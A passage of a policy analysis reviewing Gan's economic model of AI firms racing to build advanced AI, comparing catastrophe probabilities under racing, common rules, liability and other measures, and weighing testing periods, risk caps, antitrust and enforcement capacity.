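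N is the number of firms, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a firm values money received a month later. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ sets how much a month's lead improves a firm's odds of winning the prize. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. With that κ, a one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5.

A firm that cared about the danger to all three would accept a month's delay for a 0.25% reduction in that danger. Each firm counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it requires three times that reduction, which makes the first term 0.75%. The second term is 7.5%, because a firm that delays gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. Together they make the hurdle about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all the firms slow down together, none loses ground, and the hurdle falls to 0.25%.

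| Case in the model | Computing power spent on research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three firms, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two firms race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
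| Four or five firms race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One firm's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a rule binding all three firms. If one firm cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race because audits do not enter the formula, so an audited firm still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could make firms do more safety work, which reduces the danger in the model, but firms respond by going faster. If every firm raises its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing firms raise research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule, the chance is 4%.

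This conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that each firm chooses one speed for the whole period and cannot react when a rival slows down or cheats. Fudenberg and Koh let their firms react, and found that an evaluator who can show that nobody has secretly sped up may make restraint possible. An audit that every firm had to pass before a launch would also limit how fast firms could move. The Accord requires neither kind of check, so Gan is probably right about the Accord, but he has not shown that audits in general are useless against racing.

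### Assumptions behind the numbers

The risk figures in the model are unmeasured assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe for racing firms are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The top row of the table therefore shows his inputs, and the other rows show the model's results.

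The results depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also explains less of the gap. Its share depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the firms' disregard for one another's losses first, but the average over the two orders falls from 65% to 44%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the firms choose the assumed speed, because impatience and that disregard already make them go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5–10%. Those estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff, so they are not directly comparable, but someone who accepts them should put little weight on the table.

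The assumption about safety research matters more. In the model, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and safety knowledge grows steadily while capability research is delayed. If safety knowledge did not grow during a delay, an extra month would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the firms. Anyone who thinks researchers learn to control powerful models mainly by building them will expect far less from a slowdown than Gan does.

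The common rule in the second row is also close to a halt. A firm with 100,000 chips would use 60 for capability research, compared with 50,000 when racing. The recommended number is this low partly because the model leaves out customers' gains from better AI and firms' earnings from selling it along the way. It also leaves out the losses of everyone outside the industry, and counting those would favour going slower. The limited rule, with at most a year's delay, is a more realistic comparison, and the chance of catastrophe under it is still 47% in the model.

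### Forms a common rule could take

Gan's formula for the contest shows why firms might accept a shared limit that none would adopt alone. If three evenly matched firms compete, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If only one of them delays for a year, its chance falls to 17%, but if all three delay, each still has a one-in-three chance.

The rule in the model limits the share of computing power that goes to research. This would directly affect the pace of development, but officials would have to know what each chip was doing. An AI agent that writes training code for the developer uses computing power in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer, so a firm could describe research as ordinary use. Until firms have systems that classify this work reliably, officials could not enforce the limit with much confidence.

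A minimum testing period is easier to enforce. The law could require, say, 45 days between the last significant change to a frontier model and its release, and the same wait before a firm gives the model wide permissions internally. Inspectors would mainly need to check dates. A firm would gain no time by skipping tests, and every firm's launch would be delayed by about the same amount. The weakness is that firms could spend the 45 days training their next model, so the rule would protect testing without slowing research much.

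A third possibility is to cap risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate the danger from each firm and the government sets a ceiling. The group guesses that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Unlike the other two rules, a cap on risk would reward firms that found safer ways to go fast. But assessors cannot currently measure this risk well, and firms would have a strong incentive to argue for low estimates.

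Regulators could begin now with the testing period, because they could check it using records that firms already keep. They would need better information about computing power before adopting a rule on the pace of research.

### Liability, public development and fewer firms

Making firms pay for the harm they cause would reduce one of the two forces in Gan's formula. In one of his calculations, each firm counts all the danger that its own research adds but still competes for the prize. Research falls to 3.1% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Perfect liability would have roughly this effect. It would leave much more danger than a common rule, because each firm would still want to be first. Actual liability would achieve less, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns.

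A government could instead build the most advanced models itself, or with other governments, and forbid private firms to go beyond a certain level. That would end the commercial race, but the cost would be enormous. OpenAI's planned spending on computing and infrastructure alone is around seven times NASA's budget. A public developer could still race against other countries, and its managers would still have launch dates to meet and careers to advance. The government would also be supervising itself. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because critics thought its promotion of the industry had weakened its regulation.

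Having fewer firms would slow the race without any of these measures, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found. In Gan's model, two racing firms take 28 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. But a regulator who approved mergers for this reason would still leave two firms racing, and would add to the concentration of power, one of the harms that monitoring is meant to prevent.

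In the model, full openness works as well as a common rule. If every firm had to publish its research findings immediately, no firm could get ahead, and each would bear the danger its work created by adding to shared knowledge. Gan does not expect this in practice, because firms would publish late or keep some work private, and the findings would reach foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them.

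### Objections to a common rule

A rule that slows every firm equally preserves their current order, which benefits the leading firm most. A newcomer may have a better method, but the rule would stop it from using that method to catch up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to firms at the frontier, so that smaller firms can develop models freely until they reach it.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle if firms make the agreement themselves. Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly are doing something close to limiting output. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American car manufacturers, accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the case ended in a settlement. That equipment protected the public, so courts have good reason to be suspicious when an industry offers to slow down for everyone's benefit.

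American law leaves firms some room to cooperate. Gan explains that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. It is safer for a legislature or regulator to set the limit, because a firm that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Officials should also keep any talks about pace separate from talks about prices.

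The strongest objection to a rule in one country is that foreign rivals would gain from it, and the model does not include them. Its contest formula still gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose three American firms and one foreign firm are at the same level, so each has a 25% chance of the prize. If only the American firms delay for a year, the foreign firm's chance rises to 45%. If the foreign firm starts a year behind, the same delay raises its chance from 12% to 25%. A country with a long lead can therefore accept some delay, but it has to know how long its lead is, and waiting uses the lead up.

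Some rules can also bind foreign firms. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU. A required testing period before sale would treat American and Chinese models alike. It would not cover a model that a foreign firm used only in its own country, and officials would struggle to enforce it against free copies of an open-weight model. A limit on research itself would need an agreement between governments and some way for each to check that the others comply.

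Any of these rules also needs people to enforce it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents takes technical expertise and money that governments are struggling to provide. They also argue that the EU's division of work between national authorities and the AI Office could slow its response when an agent causes trouble. California's subpoenas show how much work a firm can create for a regulator by saying very little in response to a broad question. A small agency should therefore prefer rules it can check with simple evidence, such as dates and logs, and require the firm to produce that evidence. If a missing log automatically postponed a launch, the firm would have a reason to produce it quickly.

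A regulator may also come to share the industry's view. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing the EU's standards could weaken the limits on agents. Governments also have financial reasons to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that California attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so financial dependence doesn't always prevent enforcement, but it could still influence less visible decisions, such as whether to accept a firm's proposed commitments or ask for stricter ones. Legislators could check for such influence by requiring the regulator to publish each commitment it accepted beside the one its staff first recommended.
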